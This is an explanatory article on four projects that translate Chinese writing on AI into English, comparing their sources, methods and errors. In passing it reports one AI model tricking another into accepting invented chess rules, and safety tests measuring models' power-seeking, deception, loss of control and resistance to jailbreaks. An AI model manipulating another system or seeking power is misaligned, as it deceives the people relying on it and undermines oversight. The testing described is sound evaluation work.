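# ChinAI, DigiChina, CSET and Concordia AI: how Chinese writing on AI reaches English readers

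## The four projects: origins, hosts, funding and output

ChinAI, DigiChina, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Concordia AI bring Chinese writing on artificial intelligence to English-language readers. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has written the ChinAI newsletter since 2018. DigiChina, now at Stanford University, began translating and explaining Chinese technology policy in 2017. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has its own translation team. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and is the only one of the four based in China.

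All four draw on primary sources, meaning texts by the people or bodies under study, such as laws, speeches, white papers and articles. Much of this material is public. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, complained around 2020 in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that people in Washington often call Chinese technology policy a secret, when anyone who reads Chinese can learn a lot about what the government is planning. Tim Hwang, who announced a grant to DigiChina in 2018, wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that international discussion of Chinese AI policy frequently happens "in a vacuum" because the people discussing it have not seen what Chinese institutions published.

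### The public service that closed in 2013

For about forty years, the United States government did some of this work for the public. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), part of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), collected and translated foreign news. From 1974, the public could read a broad selection of its translations, updated daily, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* (2014). FBIS became the Open Source Center in 2004.

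By then the agency's translations reached readers indirectly. The Open Source Center passed some of them to the National Technical Information Service, an office of the Commerce Department, which licensed them to commercial distributors. The distributors sold subscriptions to a database called World News Connection. The database had opened in 1995 as the successor to the FBIS Daily Reports, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *World News Connection* (2024).

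J. Niles Riddel, the deputy director of FBIS, told a conference in 1992 that the service's government customers strongly supported public access because private scholars used the material and then contributed to the national debate. Many journal articles and dissertations cite FBIS translations. Copyright restrictions made the service somewhat less useful in its last years, but it still offered a searchable database going back decades.

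The CIA ended public access to the feed on 31 December 2013 but kept translating for the rest of the government. Its spokesman, Christopher White, said the feed was outdated and would cost too much to update, and that anyone could now find open sources and machine translation on the internet. His point about machine translation was weak at the time, because the programs of 2014 translated Chinese bureaucratic prose poorly. It is stronger now that large language models do most machine translation.

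The four projects may not have grown out of this service. Webster's account of how DigiChina started does not mention it, and DigiChina's first translations came three and a half years after the feed ended.

### The bills for a public translation centre

In July 2021 Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and three colleagues introduced the *Open Translation and Analysis Center Authorization Act* (2021) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its findings credit FBIS with having "nourished generations of diplomats, journalists, academics, students, and others" during the Cold War, and call the shortage of foreign-language speakers a serious handicap for American policymakers.

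The bill would have set up a federally funded research and development center, which the government pays for but does not run directly. The State Department would have been its main sponsor, and the bill encouraged the department to bring in the CIA. The center's staff would have translated official documents, speeches, military journals, papers from state-owned companies and social media posts, starting with those from China, and put as many as possible on a public website. They would also have explained who leaders were, what phrases meant and how policies had changed. They could have used AI to work faster, but would have had to check each translation for accuracy before publishing it. The bill would have authorized $85 million for fiscal year 2022 and $80 million for each of the four years after.

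The bill's sponsors wanted it for somewhat different reasons. In *Congressman Castro Introduces Bipartisan Bill* (2021), the announcement from the Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro, Castro spoke of competing and cooperating with China and Russia, while Gallagher spoke of the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists thought the center could fill the same vital role as FBIS. The bill stalled, and ProPublica's record of it ends with a referral to a subcommittee on 4 August 2021, a week after its introduction.

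Castro and Gallagher tried again in April 2024, this time with a companion bill from Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat. Castro argued in the Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro's *Castro, Gallagher, Baldwin Introduce Open Translation Center Act* (2024) that American investment in translation had declined while China and Russia had increased theirs, so rivals could end up knowing the United States better than it knew them. The funding was the same as before but on a later schedule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Open Translation Center Act of 2024* (2024) authorized $85 million for fiscal year 2024 and $80 million a year through 2028, and the U.S. Senate's *Open Translation Center Authorization Act* (2024) started a year later.

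The 2024 bills dealt more carefully with independence and copyright than the 2021 bill had. They added a board of five experts, none of whom could be a serving federal employee. The Secretary of State would appoint two, the Director of National Intelligence two, and the Register of Copyrights one. The 2021 bill had called for a Creative Commons license, which lets others reuse a text on stated terms. The 2024 bills instead classed the center's translations as works of the United States government, which have no copyright in the United States. They also directed the center to consider whether translating a text would respect copyright law and treaties before choosing it. This was a sensible precaution, because copyright had already limited World News Connection.

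Neither bill left committee. LegiList's page on the *Open Translation Center Authorization Act* lists the Senate bill's last action as its referral to the Foreign Relations Committee, in a Congress that has since ended. AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, marks the House version, the *Open Translation Center Act* (2024), as "now defunct". No successor seems to have appeared in the Congress of 2025–26, so as of late 2026 the United States has no public translation centre of this kind.

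On 1 August 2026, 中国新闻网, the website of the state news agency China News Service, published an article about the proposal, *他们申请用8000万美元“翻译中国”，却成了一场闹剧* (2026). The headline means roughly "They applied for $80 million to 'translate China', and it turned into a farce". The article predicts that lobbyists and conservative think tanks would pocket the money if Congress approved it, though the bills had been dead for nineteen months. Its main evidence is a figure for consultancy and management fees that it credits to American media without naming any outlet. It also lists DigiChina and CSET among the American efforts to "translate China", and translates the name of Scout, CSET's tool for finding Chinese news, as 侦察机, a reconnaissance aircraft.

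### DigiChina

DigiChina began informally, among people at think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people without the training to read them. Webster, then at Yale Law School's China Center, was one of them. The group later approached New America, a Washington think tank, which agreed to host the project. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University was a co-founder, and the Leiden Asia Centre became a partner. According to DigiChina, one of its first major translations was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, in which China's State Council set the goal of reaching a "world-leading level" in AI by 2030.

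The $250,000 grant that Hwang announced in June 2018 came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint venture of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. Hwang wanted it to expand DigiChina's free archive of translations for researchers, journalists and commentators. Volunteers did much of the translating. The $80 million a year proposed for the translation centre was 320 times the size of this grant.

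In June 2019 DigiChina became a joint project of New America and Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. It has published all its new work at Stanford since March 2021, and its staff republished the older work there that October, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). The Ford Foundation has replaced the Harvard and MIT initiative as DigiChina's main funder. Around 2020 Webster described a Ford grant that would "keep the lights on for two years", and in August 2026 DigiChina still named Ford as its major funder.

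The project's stated purpose is to understand Chinese technology policy "through direct engagement with primary sources", combining translation, context and expert opinion. Webster hoped it would help people of any political outlook look beyond stock phrases such as "AI arms race". By the time of that interview, more than 40 people had contributed, including professors, students and industry analysts, and the project had published more than 80 translations and analyses.

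DigiChina has never kept a regular timetable. The archive of its email newsletter has at least six issues from 2023, two from 2024 and two from the first five months of 2025, with gaps of about seven months between some of them. This is natural for a project that relies on many part-time contributors and responds to new laws and speeches as they come out, so outsiders can infer very little from a quiet half-year.

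### ChinAI

ChinAI depends on one person, Ding, who had reached the tenth issue by May 2018 and marked "Year 8" of the newsletter with issue #353 in April 2026, an average of about 44 issues a year. Ding promises only "(sometimes) weekly" translations of "Chinese-language musings on AI and related topics". The purpose is broader than policy. In describing the audio edition, *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding points to a surge of Chinese writing that sheds light on national strategy, important companies and thinkers in Chinese AI, and the ethics of the technology.

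Everyone gets the same content free, and readers who can afford it pay for a subscription. Ding compares this to the way the *Guardian* and Wikipedia raise money. He writes and edits the newsletter, but the subscriptions also pay outside contributors for their work. In the occasional "Around the Horn" issues, Ding previews ten Chinese articles and asks readers to vote for the one to translate next. Paying subscribers' votes carry extra weight, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*.

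ChinAI's translation service is cheap to run and independent, with no grant to renew or funder to please. But it has no second editor to keep it going if Ding falls ill or loses interest.

### CSET

CSET, founded in 2019, is mainly a research center, but it also publishes translations. Its translators are staff, while DigiChina relies on volunteers. Ben Murphy, the translation manager, joined after 14 years at the CIA, where he worked as a linguist, analyst, editor, instructor and translation manager, according to CSET's staff page, *Ben Murphy*. His career links CSET to the agency that used to run the public translation service, though the page does not show that Murphy worked at FBIS or the Open Source Center.

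The team's translations serve CSET's own analysts as well as the public. The 2022 report *Chokepoints* drew on a 2018 series in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily* about 35 technologies that the country had to import, and made the articles available in English for the first time. The team also translates material from other countries. One of CSET's "Translation Snapshots", short posts that introduce related translations, covers Russian AI policy.

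New translations also appear in Scout, the news-finding tool that the Chinese article mistook for an aircraft. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs Scout and sends out editors' picks every month or two.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI (安远AI) started its newsletter in the summer of 2023. In the first issue, *AI Safety in China #1*, the organization describes itself as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". It does not name its funders in that statement.

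Concordia AI's newsletter has a narrower subject than the other three projects. It is about China's part in reducing the risks of AI, especially frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, such as large-scale misuse or loss of human control. It covers diplomacy, domestic regulation and technical research. Concordia AI planned an issue about every two weeks. Brief #31 came out on 29 October 2026, and if the numbering is unbroken, the average is closer to one every five or six weeks, with other posts in between.

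Concordia AI takes part in the events it covers. It advises on AI governance, supports AI safety researchers in China and promotes international cooperation. In June 2023 it co-hosted a forum in Beijing where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke, and it then reported on the forum in the first issue of its newsletter. This role gives it access that an outside translator would struggle to get. It also gives Concordia AI an interest in showing that Chinese concern about AI safety is real and growing, which could lead it to interpret a vague official phrase as a sign of such concern.

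### What they published in 2026

| Project | Home | Since | Published in 2026 | Latest known item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | Stanford University | 2017 | Nothing known | Report on open-weight models, 16 December 2025 |
| ChinAI | Jeffrey Ding | 2018 | Nearly weekly issues | Issue #372, 24 August 2026 |
| CSET | Georgetown University | 2019 | Translations of government and Party documents | Two AI policies, in a list for May to July 2026 |
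| Concordia AI | Beijing | 2023 | Briefs, analysis, an annual report | Brief #31, 29 October 2026 |

ChinAI published the most steadily of the four projects. Ding put out 23 issues in the 25 weeks between 9 March and 24 August, and there is no sign that the newsletter stopped after that. The spring issues listed in Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* range from AI surveillance in Chinese universities to safety tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Issue #372, Ding's *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (2026), introduces a translated investigation from the Chinese outlet *LatePost* into the money behind AI-driven robots.

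CSET's 2026 translations were mostly policy documents. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), which covers late January to early March, lists a policy on AI in manufacturing and the Communist Party's priorities for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan. The next volume, ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), lists measures to finance technology start-ups and a readout of a press conference about them. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) adds a draft policy on datasets for training AI and a plan for using AI in education. These are editors' picks, so the team may well have translated more.

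The lists also indicate roughly how long translations take to reach readers. Each item appears to carry the date of the Chinese original, since the readout of a May 2025 press conference is dated May 2025. If so, the manufacturing policy reached Scout's readers within about two months, while the financing measures took about a year.

In a copy of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from 24 November 2026, the twelve most recent posts date from May to October. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote most of the briefs and analysis, on subjects including US-China talks, new Chinese export controls on AI, and the safety of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Four posts present Concordia AI's own forum, annual report or risk monitoring, and a fifth is an invitation to the forum.

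DigiChina is the one project of the four that may no longer be active. In June 2026 its home page still led with *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 report on China's open-weight models, and showed nothing dated 2026. The project may have paused, or its contributors may be working on something long. As of August 2026, its description of itself gave no indication that it had closed.

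## Which texts each project chooses, and what those texts can show

Ding argued for translating Chinese writing on AI in a 2019 essay, republished by the news site TechNode, about a year of work on the newsletter. Ding wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyse any big Western AI story within a day or two because they compete fiercely for science and technology readers. English readers get much less translation and analysis of Chinese stories, even though many of the people who know most about Chinese AI write in Chinese. In ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, Ding therefore advises reading "the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing". This should correct mistakes, especially the habit of overrating what Chinese companies can do.

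Tencent was the main example. According to headlines in 2018, China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI, but few people had examined the companies' technical work. Li Guofei, a respected thinker among Chinese investors, interviewed Tencent insiders and found that the company's algorithms still gave "a very imprecise profile of users" and that departments treated customer data as their private property. The people running WeChat's advertising algorithms worked outside the WeChat department and had no access to its data, and the engineers who worked only on improving algorithms were "pitifully few". A writer for the platform Huxiu went further and argued that of China's four giants, only Baidu and Huawei were really doing AI.

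Li's essay is only one example and covers only one company, but it suits Ding's argument well, because an outsider who looked at Tencent's user count or budget would have guessed the opposite.

### How the argument has aged

Chinese specialists still follow foreign work closely. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* introduces a paper whose four authors come from CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries. The paper cites a German working paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), Stanford's AI Index and an international list of the worst security flaws in language models.

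English readers have much better access to Chinese writing on AI than they did in 2019. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng 2026) tracked 297 stories from one week in September, 204 of them in Chinese. An AI agent drafts most of that digest, and Peng checks and edits it. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* brought an insider account from the Chinese outlet 36Kr into English. The Carnegie Endowment's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer 2025) used a Chinese standards roadmap to trace growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. Another newsletter, the China AI Bulletin, monitors government filings, standards and lab releases.

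The volume of English text is therefore a smaller problem than it was, but judgement is still scarce, as the coverage of DeepSeek's V4 model showed. When DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported "full support" from Huawei chips. A chip can run a model without having been used to train it, yet some outlets spread the story that DeepSeek and its rival Zhipu had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips. "That's just not true," Ding wrote in ChinAI that summer, and shared an article from the trade site Leiphone about a company that had done it, the delivery giant Meituan, with a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. The Chinese trade article corrected an inflated claim, much as Li's essay had in 2018.

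Ding's view that Westerners consistently overrate Chinese AI has held up less well. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from June 2023, Ding still called this overrating the number one misconception. Chinese labs had taken a year and a half to two years to match GPT-3, and Wu Dao 2.0 had attracted attention on its release but was soon forgotten. Ding also thought that Chinese companies could not, at that point, use open-source methods to spread their technology faster.

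In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model openly and shocked investors around the world. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek*, DigiChina's study of open-weight models, that keen analysts had been watching the company but that "the broader U.S. discourse did not see the lab's success coming". Webster, who co-wrote the study, later wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that China was less far behind than the world had thought.

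DeepSeek is still somewhat behind its American competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) puts V4 below them on benchmarks. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. But a reader who had learned from ChinAI to discount every Chinese release would have been badly wrong in January 2025. Translation can correct both overestimates and underestimates of Chinese AI, provided the translator keeps looking for texts that challenge the prevailing view.

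Censorship may also keep people who know a lot from writing what they know. But Ding's translations show that a good deal of criticism gets published. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro, and Ding thinks academics may be better protected when they say such things. A Chinese investigation into how algorithms set delivery drivers' deadlines drew public attention to the power of algorithms. Even state media can be frank about China's weaknesses, as in the newspaper series on imported technologies that CSET translated.

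However, these examples include only texts that were published, so they can't show what writers decided to leave out. It seems reasonable to trust Chinese writers more when they describe a company's bad product than when they describe a quarrel among China's leaders.

### One translator's sample

The "Around the Horn" votes give an idea of where Ding looks for texts. Of the twenty articles in the rounds in ChinAI issues #326 and #365, three came from CAICT and the rest from news outlets, trade sites and commentary platforms. None was a law, a regulation or a leader's speech. The subjects ranged from companion robots to an ice factory in a heatwave.

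The vote is some check on Ding's taste. Readers overwhelmingly chose the CAICT governance paper over "The People who Resist AI", the article Ding was hoping for, and Ding joked that they could be trusted to pick "the nerdy white paper". But the vote replaces one person's taste with that of a self-selected audience, in which paying members' votes count for more. The losing article was about ordinary people's objections to AI, whereas English readers of Chinese AI news already see plenty of reports from state research institutes like CAICT.

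How much this matters depends on the claim. In the 2019 essay, Ding disputed the idea that Chinese people do not care about privacy, citing a dispute between Tencent and Huawei over users' data and a Chinese research centre's assessment of the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps. A few cases are enough to refute a claim that sweeping. But neither these cases nor any number of well-chosen translations could show how many Chinese people care about privacy, or how much they care.

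### How far a text speaks for the state

Authoritativeness is how far a text speaks for the Chinese state or Communist Party. The order below is rough, and the projects overlap.

| Kind of text | What it can show | Example | Mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations in force | What the state requires | Personal Information Protection Law | DigiChina |
| Leaders' speeches and top-level plans | What the leadership wants | Xi Jinping's message to the Politburo on AI | DigiChina, CSET |
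| Drafts, standards and official warnings | What officials are preparing or worrying about | Draft policy on training datasets | CSET, Concordia AI |
| Reports by state research institutes | What advisers close to a ministry think | CAICT's safety reports | ChinAI, Concordia AI |
| Scholars' papers and lectures | What experts propose | A law school's paper on open-source risk | Concordia AI, ChinAI |
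| Trade press and blogs | What goes on inside companies | Li Guofei on Tencent | ChinAI |

A text high on this scale is not necessarily more accurate. The CAICT governance paper, whose authors' affiliations include two ministries, describes a game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek tricked ChatGPT into accepting invented rules, but Ding thinks the game was ordinary chess. Li had no official standing, yet was a better guide to Tencent's advertising department than any State Council plan could have been. But Li could not tell anyone what the government was about to do.

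ChinAI's choices are mostly at the lower end. Its readers learn about start-ups with thousands of users and almost no paying customers, but may miss a rule that will put them out of business. When the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy in 2025, CSET translated the plan, while ChinAI offered its voters a trade site's interpretation of it.

DigiChina, which set out to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language, starts with texts from China's leaders and regulators. Its home page includes a forum on Xi's Politburo message, a guide to the privacy law and a history of the rules for sending data abroad. The subject tags in its archive cover data governance, algorithms, the digital currency, semiconductors and military-civil fusion. The weakness of this approach is that a regulation shows what companies must do but not whether they do it. DigiChina's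 analysis partly fills that gap, for instance with a study of the internet regulator that opened a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after DiDi's $4.4 billion share sale in New York.

CSET has a narrower focus and translates mostly state and Party documents on technology and security, which its own analysts also need for their research. The people who write these documents are expected to sound coordinated, so a reader who saw little else could easily conclude that Beijing runs Chinese AI from the centre. Ding wrote a 2018 report partly to correct that impression, arguing that ministries, local governments and companies often work against each other. Still, official texts are the right place to start, rather than blog posts, for anyone advising the American government on what China's plans contain.

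Concordia AI chooses texts by subject, from almost anywhere on the scale. One spring 2026 issue of *AI Safety in China* covered warnings from three security agencies about the popular AI agent OpenClaw, the priorities of a national standards committee, and a lecture by the computer scientist Zhang Yaqin, who thinks the danger of AI helping people make weapons of mass destruction has risen from low to medium. A newsletter that collects every Chinese statement about frontier AI risk will make such concern look common, because its editors have no reason to mention the many speeches that leave the subject out.

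The projects sometimes report what official texts leave out. In late 2025, *AI Safety in China* noted that the official readouts from the main sessions of the World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. It concluded that experts, and not yet the top leadership, were driving the discussion of frontier risk there. A scale of authoritativeness is meant to show this distinction, and reporting it suggests that the newsletter was not trying to exaggerate official concern.

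### Open-weight models

The trade press is useful for its speed and detail. Ding covered DeepSeek V4 three days after its release, in an issue titled "DeepSeek as Road Builder". According to his list of issues, he had published two more by early June, one on the company's "Huawei-like" mission and one on CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips. An earlier preview in ChinAI described a bug that made DeepSeek V3.1 insert the character 极 ("extreme") at random into its answers, a detail that would not appear in a policy document.

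DigiChina's study came out eleven months after R1 and contains far more systematic evidence. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four model families, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5, and looked at who was using Chinese models. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on the sharing site Hugging Face, against 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new models adapted from existing ones and posted there were based on Chinese models. On one popular leaderboard, 22 open models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game leaderboards and that many benchmark scores are reported by the developers themselves.

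Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek had succeeded with little or no direct government support, though official encouragement of open source goes back at least to 2017. They also write that Beijing wants academic institutions to consider open-source work when judging performance, and they link to CSET's translation of the "AI Plus" plan, so readers can check the claim against the text. The plan is the only official document in this comparison that English readers get from CSET, and it contains much more about spreading AI than about the risks of doing so openly.

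The study found "no imminent signs of a policy shift" away from open release, but acknowledged that a serious accident could change that. Seven months later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The study was a fair reading of the evidence in December 2025, but official thinking changed faster than a project that publishes irregularly could track.

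Concordia AI did follow it. On 30 September 2026, *AI Safety in China* published Gabriel Wagner's analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open-weight models. A month later it published a brief on new export controls, described in the headline as "not the end of open weight". The newsletter had been collecting Chinese proposals on the subject for some time. In the spring, it summarised a paper by two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, who thought that open models did not yet need urgent regulation but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks, and three tiers of models based on how capable they are and how widely they could spread. The top tier would cover models that pose serious threats if malicious people get hold of them.

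Someone who read only ChinAI would know a lot about DeepSeek but little about whether Beijing might stop it from publishing its models. The Tongji paper, by contrast, is a useful guide to what regulators could do, though neither of the two people who wrote it is a regulator.

### Safety tests

In mid-2025 Ding checked whether developers were still updating three Chinese safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI models. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that the SuperCLUE group had last updated its benchmark in January 2024, and that the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had not updated theirs since December 2023. CAICT was still publishing results every quarter, but Ding concluded that the scope of its tests was shrinking. The first tests, in April 2024, had included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", while the update for early 2025 covered only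 hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

Ding withdrew this claim in March 2026, explaining in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that the earlier post had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. CAICT had tested fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

Ding may have conceded too much. *AI Safety in China*, which included that issue in its recommended reading, took the coding tests into account and still found that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucination and coding security. It also reported that a new version of the benchmark, released in February 2026, adds deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these additions, and Concordia AI could not say when CAICT would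 test the rest. Having two projects read the same institute's output is a better safeguard against misreading it than relying on either one.

CAICT's results are also limited because the institute mostly withholds the names of the models it tests, and a project cannot solve this by choosing different texts. For example, ChinAI quotes CAICT's finding that a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to induce it, but readers cannot tell which model that was.

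Concordia AI produces its own data through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from fifteen developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights*, from the first report in 2025, says Concordia AI built the platform because developers' assessments of their own models follow no common standard and one-off tests by outsiders do not show change over time. Over the preceding year, the highest risk index had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

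The platform reports results by company. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The risk from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose and then fell in three of the four areas, and the risk from Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak.

In May 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may use different tests or scales, which could account for some of the rise.

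Concordia AI has a stake in these findings, since it works on the risks that it measures. But it uses established benchmarks that other researchers can run themselves, and the results are mixed. In the 2025 report, Concordia AI found open-weight models roughly as safe as closed ones overall, which is mildly reassuring about the models that Chinese companies give away. The finding is less reassuring about models that have been downloaded because, as Hedlin points out, anyone can then modify them.

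## Full translation, summary and analysis: methods and errors

CSET usually translates a document in full and identifies its source, so its work is the easiest of the four to check. Its English version of Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) is typical. The original is a proposed law written by academics, with no official standing. On the first page CSET prints the title in both languages, along with the names and employers of all seven drafters. It names the source as the WeChat account of an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law, which posted the draft on 16 March 2024. It links to the post and to an archived copy.

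CSET dated its translation 2 May, less than seven weeks later. A company called Etcetera Language Group translated the text and Ben Murphy edited the translation, so CSET's own staff do not translate everything it publishes.

In the text, some Chinese terms follow the English in brackets. "Independent controllability" is clumsy English, but a reader who knows some Chinese will recognise 自主可控 beside it as a stock phrase about not depending on foreign technology. Footnotes explain the harder choices. According to one, "within the PRC" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which matters to any company wondering whether the law would apply to it.

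CSET's notes also help readers catch its mistakes. The term 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which suggests a machine that thinks like a person, or general-purpose AI. In a footnote to Article 17, the translator chooses "general AI" because the draft defines the term by a system's broad abilities, not by its resemblance to human thought. But the sentence to which the footnote is attached still uses "AGI". Anyone who skipped the note would think the drafters wanted the state to support research on humanlike AI.

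The subtitle is a more serious problem. CSET translates 学者建议稿 as "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", which reads as if the government had sent scholars a draft for comment. The Chinese means a draft proposed by scholars. The introduction adds to the confusion by calling the text a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law". Only the list of drafters, six academics and an engineer from CAICT, shows whose proposal it is.

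### Excerpts, summaries and commentary

Ding gives ChinAI's readers the most interesting passages first. In the 2024 issue *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, Ding introduces an article by a professional translator, quotes several paragraphs in English and comments between them. The issue links to the full translation and to the original on the *Financial Times*' Chinese site. Readers can therefore check whether the excerpts represent the whole article fairly, but only those who read Chinese can check the translation. Ding is modest about the quality of ChinAI's translations, comparing them to the soup noodles at a "hole-in-the-wall shop" that the locals love.

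Concordia AI mostly summarises. Its *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) covers an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials. Under "Background", it reports what Xi said and links to the Chinese and English readouts. Under "Implications", it gives its own interpretation that the leadership was paying more attention to AI development and safety. It also includes evidence against that interpretation, noting that the readout never mentions generative AI and that the guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public.

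These headings make it easy to separate reporting from opinion, but some opinions are hard to check. Concordia AI says, for example, that the Chinese government had never before used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. A reader would have to search years of official statements to confirm that.

DigiChina held an expert forum on the same session. People who can't read the original can use a forum to see where specialists agree and disagree. DigiChina also publishes a lexicon that explains how Chinese writers use particular terms. The entry on "agentic AI" starts with Manus, an AI agent that a China-linked company released in March 2025, and the question of whether it was a sign that China would lead in systems that act on a user's behalf. Readers can use such an entry to check whether the English word in other translations means what they had assumed.

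Scout's summaries are the shortest, usually a single sentence with the outlet, the date and a link. In a February 2026 item, ETO reports that Chinese makers of the machines that print the most advanced chips are ten years behind ASML, their Dutch rival, though the gap is narrowing. ETO does not say in the summary who made this estimate or how. Scout is good for finding articles, but its summaries are not safe to cite without opening the article.

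Some texts have two full translations, so readers who don't know Chinese can compare them and ask a specialist about the places where they differ. For example, CSET and DigiChina each translated a speech that Xi gave to scientists in September 2020, and CSET's introduction to *Xi Jinping Speech at the Symposium of Scientists* (2020) links to DigiChina's version.

### Safety or security

The word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security, causes the most trouble. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), a translation of the Party's priorities for the next five-year plan, explains in a note that safety is protection from accidental harm and security is protection from deliberate harm, and that the translator chooses one or both each time the word appears. For example, the translation describes China's planned energy system as both "safe" and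 "secure", where the Chinese uses only one word.

In the scholars' draft, CSET's translators also chose between "safety" and "security" case by case. Article 8 requires developers to protect "AI security", while Article 9 has them assess "safety risks". An English reader may think the subject has changed, though a Chinese reader would have no reason to. Under Article 29, government buyers are to prefer "safe and reliable" AI products. If the translators had written "secure and reliable", the article would look much more like a preference for suppliers that Beijing trusts.

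Concordia AI usually translates *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", as "safety". Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an "AI Safety Standards System" drafted by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The draft covers 24 current and future standards, on subjects including cyberattacks and loss of control. "AI Security Standards System" would be an equally correct title, but many readers would then expect a document about cybersecurity.

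The same issue reports that another Politburo session placed AI risks under "public security", together with production safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. The usual Chinese terms for all four contain *anquan*, but the English terms mix "safety" and "security". "AI safety" isn't wrong here, but a newsletter that always uses it will make Chinese officials sound more like Western researchers worried about runaway AI than they may be. Always using "security" would create the opposite impression.

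Writing both "safety" and "security" is a reasonable compromise. Ding used "Safety/Security" in the title of the ChinAI issue on CAICT's governance report, though the issue on CAICT's 2026 tests has only "Safety". Concordia AI also used both words when it summarised an essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, who wants technologies to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". In its comments on the essay, however, Concordia AI drops "secure" and takes the slogan as a sign that Chen is concerned about losing control of AI.

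That is a lot to infer from a slogan. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often refers to China's control over its own supplies, as in the phrase CSET translated as "independent controllability". In the previous issue, Concordia AI had found the same slogan in an essay from a think tank close to the security services, and noted that the essay did not explicitly address loss of control. That more cautious reading seems right for Chen's essay too.

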